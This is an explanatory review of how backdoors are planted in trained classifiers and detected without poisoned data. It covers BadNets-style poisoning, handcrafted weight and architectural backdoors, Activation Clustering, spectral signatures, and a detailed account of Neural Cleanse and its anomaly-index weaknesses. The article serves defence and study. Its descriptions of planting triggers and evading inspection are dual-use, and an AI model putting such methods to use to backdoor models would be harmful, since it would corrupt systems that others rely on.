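# Checking a trained model for backdoors without the poisoned data: label-by-label inspection and explanation heatmaps

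## Backdoors in trained models and the places to look for them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. Some researchers call it a Trojan. The problem concerns anyone who uses a model that somebody else trained. Training a large neural network takes a great deal of computing, so people often hire a service to do it, or download a finished network and adapt it to their own task. Research on these attacks took off in 2017. Much of it since then has addressed how someone who receives a finished model can find a backdoor before using it, with some ordinary test samples but no example of the trigger.

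### How a classifier arrives at a label

Most of this work deals with image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. The network takes in an image as a long row of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer yields one raw score per label, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

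yᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three labels and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, which is always the label with the highest logit.

During training, a loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, and the training program changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. It chooses the direction of each step using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The same calculation works for pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the image shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score of a chosen label. Defenders use this input gradient to search for patterns that push images towards a label and to map the pixels on which an output depends.

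Two image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ten labels. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains photographs of road signs, with 43 labels. Both are easy by current standards, and research in this field often relies on easy datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and more than a million images.

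### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It considers a user who specifies a network's architecture, pays an outside trainer to find the weights, and accepts the result if its accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer wants to pass that check and still control the model. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a detector for US traffic signs, built on 8,612 images in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a yellow square, scaled to the size of a Post-it note on the sign, onto copies of stop-sign images, relabeled the copies "speed limit", and trained the network on altered and ordinary images together.

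The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Pictures of a bomb and of a flower worked better as triggers, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

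A backdoor can also survive adaptation to a new task. Gu and colleagues backdoored a US traffic-sign network so that a yellow square on a sign made it predict a random wrong label, then retrained its last layers to classify Swedish signs. The adapted network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the backdoor-free baseline, but only 61.6% when the yellow square was present. In the original network's last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded to it in the Swedish network. This is encouraging for defenders because it means the attack leaves a trace in the model itself.

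Testing for accuracy will not find a backdoor, because the test set does not contain the trigger. In the MNIST experiments in *BadNets*, one trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no test image could set off the backdoor by accident. They tried all 90 ways of getting one digit misread as another. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, while at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

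The traffic-sign results vary more than the averages suggest. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user could detect this drop only by comparing the network with one of the same design that had no backdoor, and a user who already had such a network would have little reason to buy another. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical, because a three-by-three patch of greyscale pixels allows 256⁹ patterns, about 5 × 10²¹, for each position in the image.

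### Describing a trigger and measuring an attack

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the stamping of a trigger onto an image as one formula. In slightly changed notation it reads:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original image, x′ is the stamped one, and p is the pattern, an image of the same size that contains the trigger's colours. The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which applies to all colour channels. The original pixel stays where m is 0, the pattern replaces it where m is 1, and values in between blend the two. For example, a pixel of brightness 200 under a black pattern with m = 0.25 ends up at 150. For the yellow square, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. To overlay a faint image on the whole picture, an attacker sets m to a small value everywhere. The sum of the entries of m roughly measures how much of the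 image the trigger replaces.

Some triggers do not fit the formula, including slight geometric warps of the whole image, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and triggers for which a generator network produces a new pattern for each input (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). These attacks violate the assumption behind a defence that searches for one fixed m and p.

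The target label is the label that the attacker wants the model to give, "speed limit" in the example. A source class is a class whose images the trigger is meant to redirect to that label, in this case stop signs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label t, written Pr[f(x′) = t], where f(x′) is the label that the model gives to the stamped image. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker altered. Abad and colleagues found 1% and 5% to be the most common rates in the literature. In a "clean-label" attack, the altered images keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot by eye. Abad and colleagues note that evaluations of defences rarely include such attacks.

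Triggers also differ in which inputs they work on. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a white square in the corner turns any digit into a 4. Other triggers work only on certain source classes, so the same sticker might turn a stop sign into a speed limit but have no effect on a warning sign. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call these class-agnostic and class-specific attacks, and observe that most attacks and defences in the literature are class-agnostic. The difference matters for detection because a class-agnostic trigger creates a general shortcut to one label, whereas a class-specific trigger leaves most of the model's predictions unchanged even when it is present. *BadNets* also contains an attack with no single target, in which the trigger turns each digit into the next one up, so every label is the target for one source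 class. This attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, the better-known way to fool a classifier. An attacker makes an adversarial example by computing a small change to one particular image, and this can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model, but it gives the attacker a reusable trigger of their own choosing.

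### Four groups of defence

Gao and colleagues sorted the defences of their time into blind removal, offline inspection, online inspection and removal after detection.

Blind removal methods try to remove backdoors from a model without first checking whether it has any, so they also alter clean models. Fine-Pruning, an early example, deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images, on the theory that a backdoor occupies neurons the model doesn't otherwise use, and then briefly retrains the network to restore its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to a GTSRB network, the network's performance fell rapidly.

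Online inspection checks inputs while the system is running. STRIP, one such method, overlays each incoming image with a series of other images and compares the model's predictions. The predictions vary widely for an ordinary image but tend to stay on the target label for one with a trigger, because the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture. STRIP does not require knowing what the trigger looks like, but it delays each answer and can detect the backdoor only once an attacker is already using it.

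A defender who has detected a backdoor and reconstructed its trigger can try to repair the model by stamping the trigger onto clean images, labelling them correctly and training the model a little further on them. This is meant to weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. How well it works depends on the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which, in the worst case, the original trigger still worked about half the time after such a repair.

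The remaining category is offline inspection, which happens before anyone uses the model. Gao and colleagues divide it by what the defender examines. Data inspection looks for poisoned samples in the training set. Activation Clustering, for example, runs every training sample through the network, records the activity of the last hidden layer, and splits the samples of each label into two clusters. A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign may carry the same label but produce different activity in that layer, so the clusters can separate them. A defender without the training set cannot use this method.

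Model inspection assumes the defender has no poisoned data, which Gao and colleagues call more realistic. The defender has the trained network and usually some clean images. Several methods test each label in turn for signs of a planted shortcut. Others compute explanation heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to an output, and look for a label whose maps are odd. Another approach trains a second classifier on about two thousand clean and two thousand backdoored networks to judge whether a new network has a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, also describes weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a network's parameters without running any input through it. Weight analysis is fast, and it did best on small models for which the teams had reference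 models to compare.

### Whether the grouping still holds

The distinction between inspecting data and inspecting models is still in use, for example in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), which sorts defences into data-level and model-level ones. The 2020 scheme's list of four has held up less well because it mixes when a defender acts with what the defender does. Abad and colleagues sort defences by stage (before, during or after training) and separately record whether a method runs online or offline and whether it finds bad samples, finds backdoors or removes them. By their count, nearly 60% of the defences work after training, 33% during training and fewer than 5% before it. The 2020 scheme has no separate group for defences during training; Gao and colleagues put one such method, which trains many networks on noisy copies of the data, under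 blind removal.

Recent papers mostly follow the stages but draw the boundaries between them differently. Abad and colleagues include methods that filter inputs at run time under "post-training". *TimeGuard* (2026) puts run-time detection in a separate group and uses "post-training" for repair, while *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses the term for deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor and which label it targets. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) reserves "model inspection" for methods such as the heatmap-based NeuronInspect and puts Neural Cleanse under "trigger reconstruction", whereas Gao and colleagues count both as model inspection. Their broader sense is more useful here because the two methods start from the same materials and address the same question.

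According to *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), most detectors that examine a trained classifier compute one statistic for each class and report a backdoor when the value for some class is a significant outlier. This approach requires a list of classes, which a language model that writes free text does not have.

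## What the defender is assumed to have, and why doing without poisoned data is called realistic

Gao and colleagues regard model inspection as more realistic than data inspection, and four arguments support this view. First, poisoned data reach the defender only when the attacker works by contributing to a dataset. Second, people who buy or download a model rarely receive its training data. Third, some backdoors involve no poisoned dataset. Fourth, a defender who waits for an input containing the trigger will see it only during the attack. Each argument holds in many cases but not all. Defenders who do without poisoned data also give up samples from which they can learn a great deal.

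### What poisoned samples reveal

Activation Clustering was designed for a user who trains a network on data from untrusted sources, such as crowdworkers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker can alter some samples and their labels but cannot manipulate the training process. The user trains on all the data, then compresses each sample's activity in the last hidden layer to ten numbers and splits each label's samples into two clusters. This can separate poisoned samples from clean ones because the network responds to different features in each. Among samples labeled as speed-limit signs, for example, it responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in the clean ones and to a stop sign plus a sticker in the poisoned ones.

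The clustering step always produces two groups, even for a clean label, so the user needs a further test. In the test that Chen and colleagues found best, the user removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and has it classify the removed samples. The cluster counts as poisoned if fewer of these samples get their dataset label than get the most common other label. For the digit 0 in MNIST, the ratio of the first count to the second was 0.01 for a poisoned cluster and 15.18 for one from the clean dataset. Another test, which takes less computation, compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean labels often split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas labels with 15% poisoned samples typically split 85 to 15.

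With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the raw pixels were clustered the same way. The user can also see the trigger. A mosaic of the suspect "speed limit" cluster showed stop signs with a sticker on them, and in a set of film reviews, the main topics of the smaller cluster included a nonsense signature that the researchers had added as the trigger. Knowing the source class also makes repair easier. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training on them for 14 passes, whereas training a new network took 80 passes over the full dataset. In a network trained on 33% poisoned data, this reduced the error on clean and triggered digits combined from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%.

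Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each sample its own score instead. For all samples with one label, let rᵢ be the activity that sample i produces in a late layer, written as a vector, and r̄ the mean of these vectors. Let v be the direction in which the vectors vary most. The score is

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

If the label contains a group of poisoned samples, the gap between that group and the clean samples tends to determine v, so the poisoned samples score high. The user estimates the largest number of poisoned samples they expect, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring samples, and trains again. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups separate almost completely if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction.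 If 5% of the samples are poisoned, the means have to be about 11σ apart, and a smaller share requires a larger gap.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, where each label had 5,000 images, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the network assign the attacker's label to about 90% of test images with the trigger. Removing the high-scoring images and retraining brought this rate to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. But the user has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and Gao and colleagues point out that nobody knows this number in practice.

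Both ideas are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the scores to models trained on program code, and *SCR* (2026) searches a full training set with the help of a small set of labelled clean samples. But having the poisoned samples doesn't guarantee finding them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified the affected class and let the method flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of source and target class, and at best almost half. The poisoned images produced internal activity in the model close to that produced by ordinary images of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also warns that poisoned and clean samples separate poorly when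 the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues dealt successfully with triggers that included single pixels.

### Who receives the training data

Gao and colleagues list six ways an attacker can plant a backdoor: through collected training data, outsourced training, pretrained models, collaborative learning, the code of machine-learning frameworks, and the system after deployment. They consider data inspection feasible only for collected data. They argue that in the other cases the attacker is very unlikely to reveal anything containing the trigger before using it.

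Outsourcing is the least obvious of these cases, because the user often supplies the training data. A dishonest trainer can add poisoned samples to a private copy, as in the traffic-sign attack from *BadNets*, and return only the weights. The user will then find no poisoned samples in the original dataset. They do have plenty of clean data, which someone who downloads a model may not. In collaborative learning, many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. The server that combines their contributions is not allowed to look at the data, because the arrangement is meant to keep them private.

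The TrojAI programme gave priority to defences that work on trained models for the same reason. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get their models from vendors or open-source repositories, or adapt existing foundation models, and often have little or no view of the original training data. Apart from some limited work, searching for poisoned samples was outside the programme's initial scope. This reasoning depends on what buyers can see, so it would hold even if inspecting the data were more accurate than inspecting the model. Reese and colleagues still conclude that robust security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain.

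This reasoning doesn't apply to a team that trained its own model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which deals with language models, distinguishes a defender who trains the model, holds the data and controls the training algorithm from one who receives a trained model and has only its parameters. The first defender would discard useful evidence by ignoring the training data. For critical applications, Gao and colleagues recommend that the provider collect the data and train the model in-house, which would rule out most, if not all, backdoor attacks.

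Abad and colleagues criticise the field for concentrating on defences that respond to attacks that have already succeeded. They believe defences before and during training are more effective and deserve more study, but accept that these are impractical for someone who downloads a pretrained model, because the training data may be inaccessible. Assuming that the defender has no poisoned data is therefore realistic for people who receive models, but much less so for those who make them.

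### Backdoors without a poisoned dataset

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did so in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by directly changing a trained network's weights, which required no access to the training data. Their attack succeeded on more than 96% of triggered inputs across four datasets and four network designs, and it could evade many existing defences.

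A backdoor can also be hidden in the architecture, the plan of layers and connections that users often copy from published code. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection from the input image to a late layer of the network. A fixed component on this connection outputs zero for ordinary images and a large signal when a small checkerboard is present, which disrupts everything after it. In one test, the researchers discarded all of such a network's weights and retrained it from random values on a different dataset, without tampering. The checkerboard still reduced its accuracy eightfold, to chance, while backdoors planted through poisoned data or through the weights disappeared after the same retraining.

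A user in this position might have every training sample, and all of them might be clean. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, therefore describes them as immune to data cleansing. Gao and colleagues describe a related attack that alters the code that computes the loss. The altered code generates triggered inputs during training, so poisoned samples exist briefly but are never in the dataset that the user could inspect.

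These attacks show that a clean dataset doesn't prove a model is clean, but they are weaker evidence that inspecting the model will work better. The attack by Bober-Irizar and colleagues makes the network give wrong labels but doesn't let the attacker choose which ones, and many of the methods that test labels one by one look for a label chosen by the attacker. Hong and colleagues designed their attack to evade defences that examine the model. Reese and colleagues also report that poisoning the data is the most common way of planting a backdoor in the research literature. A typical backdoored model was therefore trained on poisoned samples that the defender doesn't have.

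### Waiting for the trigger

The remaining source of poisoned samples is the attack itself. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, argue that by the time a model receives a triggered input, "it is too late" to detect the backdoor. They raise this objection against SentiNet, which finds the part of an image that most influences the output and checks whether it works as a trigger. This can find the trigger only if the image contains it. They reject Activation Clustering on similar grounds, since a model's users have no poisoned samples to cluster.

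A run-time check can still prevent harm if it comes before anyone acts on the model's answer. Gao and colleagues describe run-time methods that refuse a suspicious input and raise an alarm, in which case the first triggered input exposes the backdoor and does no damage. The objection that such checks come too late is stronger where decisions cannot wait. A car that has to respond to a road sign has little time for extra checks, and its maker would want to know about a backdoor before selling it.

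Run-time checks also cover tampering after deployment. An attacker who gets into the computer running a model can alter the weights in its memory, for example by exploiting a hardware fault that flips individual bits. Gao and colleagues note that offline inspection before deployment does not help against this, because the model was clean when the defender examined it.

### Clean data and access to the model

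Abad and colleagues describe a trusted set of clean samples, not used in training, as a standard assumption in the literature. If the samples are labeled, the defender can use them to measure accuracy and to retrain the model if it has a backdoor. Detection doesn't always require the labels. Huang and colleagues, for instance, compute a heatmap for every possible label on each clean image, whatever the image shows.

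Chen and colleagues, by contrast, designed Activation Clustering to work without trusted data because checking samples by hand is expensive. They criticised earlier defences that required 10,000 to 60,000 verified samples for MNIST. Which assumption is more realistic depends on who the defender is. Someone who gathers data from the public can easily get a possibly poisoned dataset but will struggle to get a verified one, while someone who downloads a model may have only a few clean test images.

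A defender without any of the original data may be able to use similar images from elsewhere. Abad and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect clean training data for models shared through public repositories such as Hugging Face, and suggest using other samples from the same distribution. The most demanding case is "data-free" detection, which *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* defines as having no training samples, test samples, or similar substitutes. Going without data can reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues judge that DeepInspect, which first reconstructs stand-in training data from the model, seems to detect backdoors less well than Neural Cleanse, and they attribute this to its lack of access to data.

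Access to the model varies as well. Abad and colleagues call a case white-box when the defender has the architecture, weights, training details and training data, black-box when the defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and grey-box otherwise. By this definition, a downloaded model without its training data is a grey-box case, although many papers use "white-box" for any method that can read the weights.

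Recent papers combine these assumptions in many ways. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns models that locate several objects in a picture, and *ArcGen* (2025) describes a detector meant to work across different network designs. The table compares their requirements with those of two methods already mentioned.

| Work | Data the defender holds | Access to the model |
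|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Clean images | Weights and gradients |
| *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* | A few clean images, and how often each class occurred in training | Candidate detections before the removal of overlapping ones; no weights |
| *ArcGen* | No training samples, but knowledge of their general distribution | The probability of each class |
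| *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* | None | The architecture and the scores from the last block |

Some of these requirements are harder to meet than they look. The object-detection paper justifies its use of class frequencies partly by noting that TrojAI supplies such statistics, along with clean example images, for each of its models. But what a test programme supplies is weak evidence of what a seller would provide. The paper's other argument, that many public models come with a description of their training data, is more relevant. The random-probing method needs no gradients, but the defender has to feed numbers directly into the last block of the network, which an ordinary online prediction service would not allow. *STEP* (2026), a defence for audio models, assumes the most restricted access, in which an outside auditor sees only the predicted label for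 each input, without probabilities.

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by following gradients through the network. A customer who can only send in images and read the answers has no direct access to those gradients, so it is misleading that Gao and colleagues list the method as black-box in their comparison of defences. They may use the term because the method doesn't examine individual neurons to find a backdoor.

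### Whether the buyer can do the inspecting

People outsource training because they lack computing power or expertise. Gao and colleagues concede that model inspection usually requires a good deal of both, so the users who need it most may be unable to do it. They rate the computing power and expertise required as medium for Activation Clustering and spectral signatures, and high for Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect. Inspection is difficult partly because a defender without poisoned samples has to search for what those samples would have shown.

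The objection has weakened somewhat since 2020. The random-probing method takes about 13 milliseconds per model and is intended partly for auditing whole repositories of shared models. A repository's operator could inspect each model once for everyone who downloads it. This would not cover models that a trainer delivers privately to a single customer.

Detectors that learn from examples are harder to defend on these grounds. *ArcGen* has the defender train clean and backdoored models for comparison, and the meta-classifiers that Gao and colleagues review require thousands of such models. To train the backdoored ones by poisoning, the defender makes poisoned data by inventing triggers and stamping them onto training samples. These methods don't need the attacker's poisoned data, but their success may depend on how closely the invented triggers resemble the real one. Abad and colleagues doubt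 that extra models are a realistic requirement for large networks or datasets, because the defender often has to train them from scratch.

Gao and colleagues suggest that buyers who can do none of this order the same model from several trainers who are unlikely to collude, or download several from different sources, and accept an answer only when most of the models agree. Even if every model had a backdoor, the attackers would probably have chosen different triggers. The buyer doesn't need to inspect anything, but has to pay for several models and run them all.

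## Finding the smallest trigger for every label: Neural Cleanse

A defender who has no poisoned samples can try to recover a trigger from the model itself. For each label, Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to nearly every image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *TABOR* that Neural Cleanse might be the only method at the time that could inspect a model without its training data. Many later researchers built on it or, like Huang and colleagues with NeuronInspect, compared their own methods with it.

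The method needs the trained network and some labelled clean images. It also requires that most labels have no backdoor, because it judges each label by comparing it with the rest.

### The shortcut argument

Suppose a trigger T makes the model give label t to any image. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that, applied to every image alike, moves them all to t. Stamping T onto the images is one such change, so the smallest one cannot be larger than T:

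δ(t) ≤ |T|

Attackers usually keep triggers small so that nobody notices them. A label without a backdoor offers no such shortcut. To make a network see a speed limit in every picture, a single pattern has to outweigh whatever normally identifies a stop sign, a no-entry sign and forty other signs. Wang and colleagues expect this to take a far larger change, which gives the full claim:

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

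Neural Cleanse illustrates this with three labels, A, B and C, whose images lie in that order along a line. In a clean model, an image of C must move across all of B's region to reach A. A backdoor adds a second direction, the presence of the trigger, and a short move in that direction takes any image of B or C into A.

The first inequality is true by definition for any trigger that works on all images. The second is an expectation about attackers and networks. It can fail if the trigger is large, which raises the limit on δ(t), or if some labels are easy to reach even without tampering. Gao and colleagues describe universal adversarial patches, patterns that an attacker computes for a finished model to fool it on many different images. They call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because clean models have this weakness too. They add that a planted trigger usually succeeds much more often, especially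 when the attacker wants one particular label.

Earlier researchers had suggested looking at a model's mistakes on clean images, which might lean towards the target label. Wang and colleagues tried this simpler method, but it consistently failed to expose the backdoor in one of their traffic-sign networks.

### Searching for the trigger

Nobody can compute δ exactly for a deep network, so Neural Cleanse approximates it by optimisation. It uses the stamping formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, with the network's weights fixed and the mask m and pattern p unknown. For a candidate label t, the program looks for the m and p that minimise

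−log yₜ(x′) + λ·‖m‖₁

averaged over the clean images x. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, where yₜ(x′) is the probability that the model gives to label t for the stamped image. The term equals 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when it is 0.99. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries. The weight λ determines how much reliability the search will give up for a smaller mask. Because the entries need not be exactly 0 or 1, the program can adjust the mask by following gradients, as it does for the pattern.

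A λ that is too small leaves the mask larger than necessary, and one that is too large produces a tiny mask that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with label t. The program file for this step, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts with λ at zero, so the search first finds any pattern that works. After ten successive steps with at least 99% success, the program sets λ to a preset starting value. From then on, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after every ten successive steps at or above 99%, and divides it by about 1.8 after every ten successive steps below 99%. The mask shrinks until the pattern starts to fail, grows a little, and shrinks again. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%. It can stop early once λ has been both raised and lowered and none of the last twenty steps has reduced the best mask by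 more than 1%.

The defender repeats the search for every label, so a network with 43 labels yields 43 masks. The recovered patterns all work about equally well, because the program holds every search to the same success rate. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Across four kinds of backdoor, the patterns recovered for the target label succeeded on 99.3% to 99.5% of images, within about 0.6 percentage points of those for other labels. The defender can therefore use only the size of the mask to tell a label with a backdoor from one without.

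The search always returns something, even for a clean model. Guo and colleagues explain that the loss of a deep network has many local minima, points that are better than those nearby but not the best overall, and the search will settle in one of them whatever the label. Local minima can also hide a backdoor. Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, points out that the formula multiplies the mask by the pattern, and that a search adjusting both at once can get stuck before it reaches the smallest trigger. The norm found for a label is therefore an upper estimate of δ. If that estimate is much too high for the target label, the label may look like all the others.

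### The anomaly index

To decide whether the smallest norm is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues compare it with the median of all the norms. They measure how far each norm lies from the median and take the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, write the resulting score for the smallest norm as a formula, here in slightly changed notation:

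anomaly index = |min(n) − median(n)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here n is the list of norms, one per label. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The score uses medians because one extreme value barely moves them, whereas it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag any label that scores above 2 if its norm is below the median, since an unusually large norm only means that the label is hard to reach.

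Take a model with ten labels and these norms:

16, 60, 75, 85, 95, 105, 115, 125, 140, 150

The median is 100, halfway between 95 and 105. The distances from it are 84, 40, 25, 15, 5, 5, 15, 25, 40 and 50, and their median is 25. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 37.07. The first label scores 84 / 37.07 = 2.27, and the defender flags it.

If the attacker used a somewhat larger trigger and the first norm were 36, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the score would drop to 64 / 37.07 = 1.73 and the defender would miss the backdoor. A norm of 36 is still far below the next smallest, 60, but the other labels' norms vary so much that only a norm below about 26 would be flagged. Detection therefore depends on how much the clean labels' norms vary as well as on the trigger.

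Wang and colleagues state that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and that with an index above 3, the probability that the model is infected exceeds 99.7%. These percentages come from the normal distribution and describe a single value. In that distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the median. If the norms in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one false flag would be roughly one in five with ten labels and over 60% with 43. Real norms aren't normally distributed, since they cannot fall below zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution is lopsided. The threshold of 2 is best understood as a rule of thumb that worked in their experiments.

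### Two labels or only a few

The index is useless for a classifier with two labels. Call the norms a and b, with a smaller than b. The median lies halfway between them, so both are (b − a)/2 away from it, and the MAD is also (b − a)/2. The two cancel, which leaves

(b − a)/2 ÷ [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

In a two-label model, norms of 10 and 1,000 give the same score as norms of 10 and 11. Qiu and colleagues, who published this proof, conclude that Neural Cleanse will classify every two-label model as clean, whether or not it has a backdoor.

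This excludes some important applications, such as disease diagnosis and classifying texts as positive or negative, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) mention in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. They add that accuracy also suffers when there are more than two classes but still only a few, because the defender has too few values to learn what is normal. With three labels, for instance, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring norms. A clean model with norms of 70, 100 and 110 would have a MAD of 10, so its first label would score 2.02 and be flagged.

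Xiang and colleagues propose judging each label separately, without comparing it to the others, so their method can also be used when there are only two labels. They compute a minimal pattern that changes the model's answer for one image and measure how often such patterns also work on other images of the same class. An average rate above one half indicates a backdoor.

### Results on six backdoored networks

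Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four of which they poisoned themselves, following *BadNets*. Of these four, one classifies MNIST digits, one recognises GTSRB road signs, and two recognise faces from the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image, and 10% to 20% of the training images contained it.

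The remaining two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, also recognise faces and came from the researchers who invented a different attack, which Wang and colleagues call the Trojan Attack. The attacker starts with a finished model, designs a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons, and then retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target label. The trigger in each network covered 7% of the image.

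All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In every backdoored network, the target label had a smaller norm than any label without a backdoor. The researchers had used training images for the search, which a buyer may not have, so they repeated the test with half of the test images, which for PubFig meant only 325 images of 65 people. The backdoored networks again had indices above 3, and the clean ones stayed below 2.

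The method was less precise at identifying the target label. On four networks it flagged only the correct label. On Trojan Square it also flagged one other label, and on YouTube Face, which has 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 others. That is close to the 29 false flags a normal distribution would produce among that many labels, although no label passed the threshold in the clean version of the same network. Wang and colleagues don't consider these errors a problem in practice. It is useful to know that the extra labels are unusually easy to reach, and repairing them as if they had backdoors reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But on YouTube Face, someone trying to identify whom the attacker wanted to impersonate would still have 24 candidates.

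### Comparing the recovered triggers with the planted ones

The table gives Wang and colleagues' mask norms for the planted and recovered triggers. It also shows how often the planted trigger worked before and after they used the recovered trigger to repair the network.

| Network | Labels | Planted norm | Recovered norm | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
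| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

Every recovered trigger was smaller than the planted one, as the first inequality predicts. In the four *BadNets*-style networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the right corner of the image and looked roughly like the original, with some pixels missing and some in the wrong colour. The network may not have learned the exact square, and the search removes any pixel it doesn't need.

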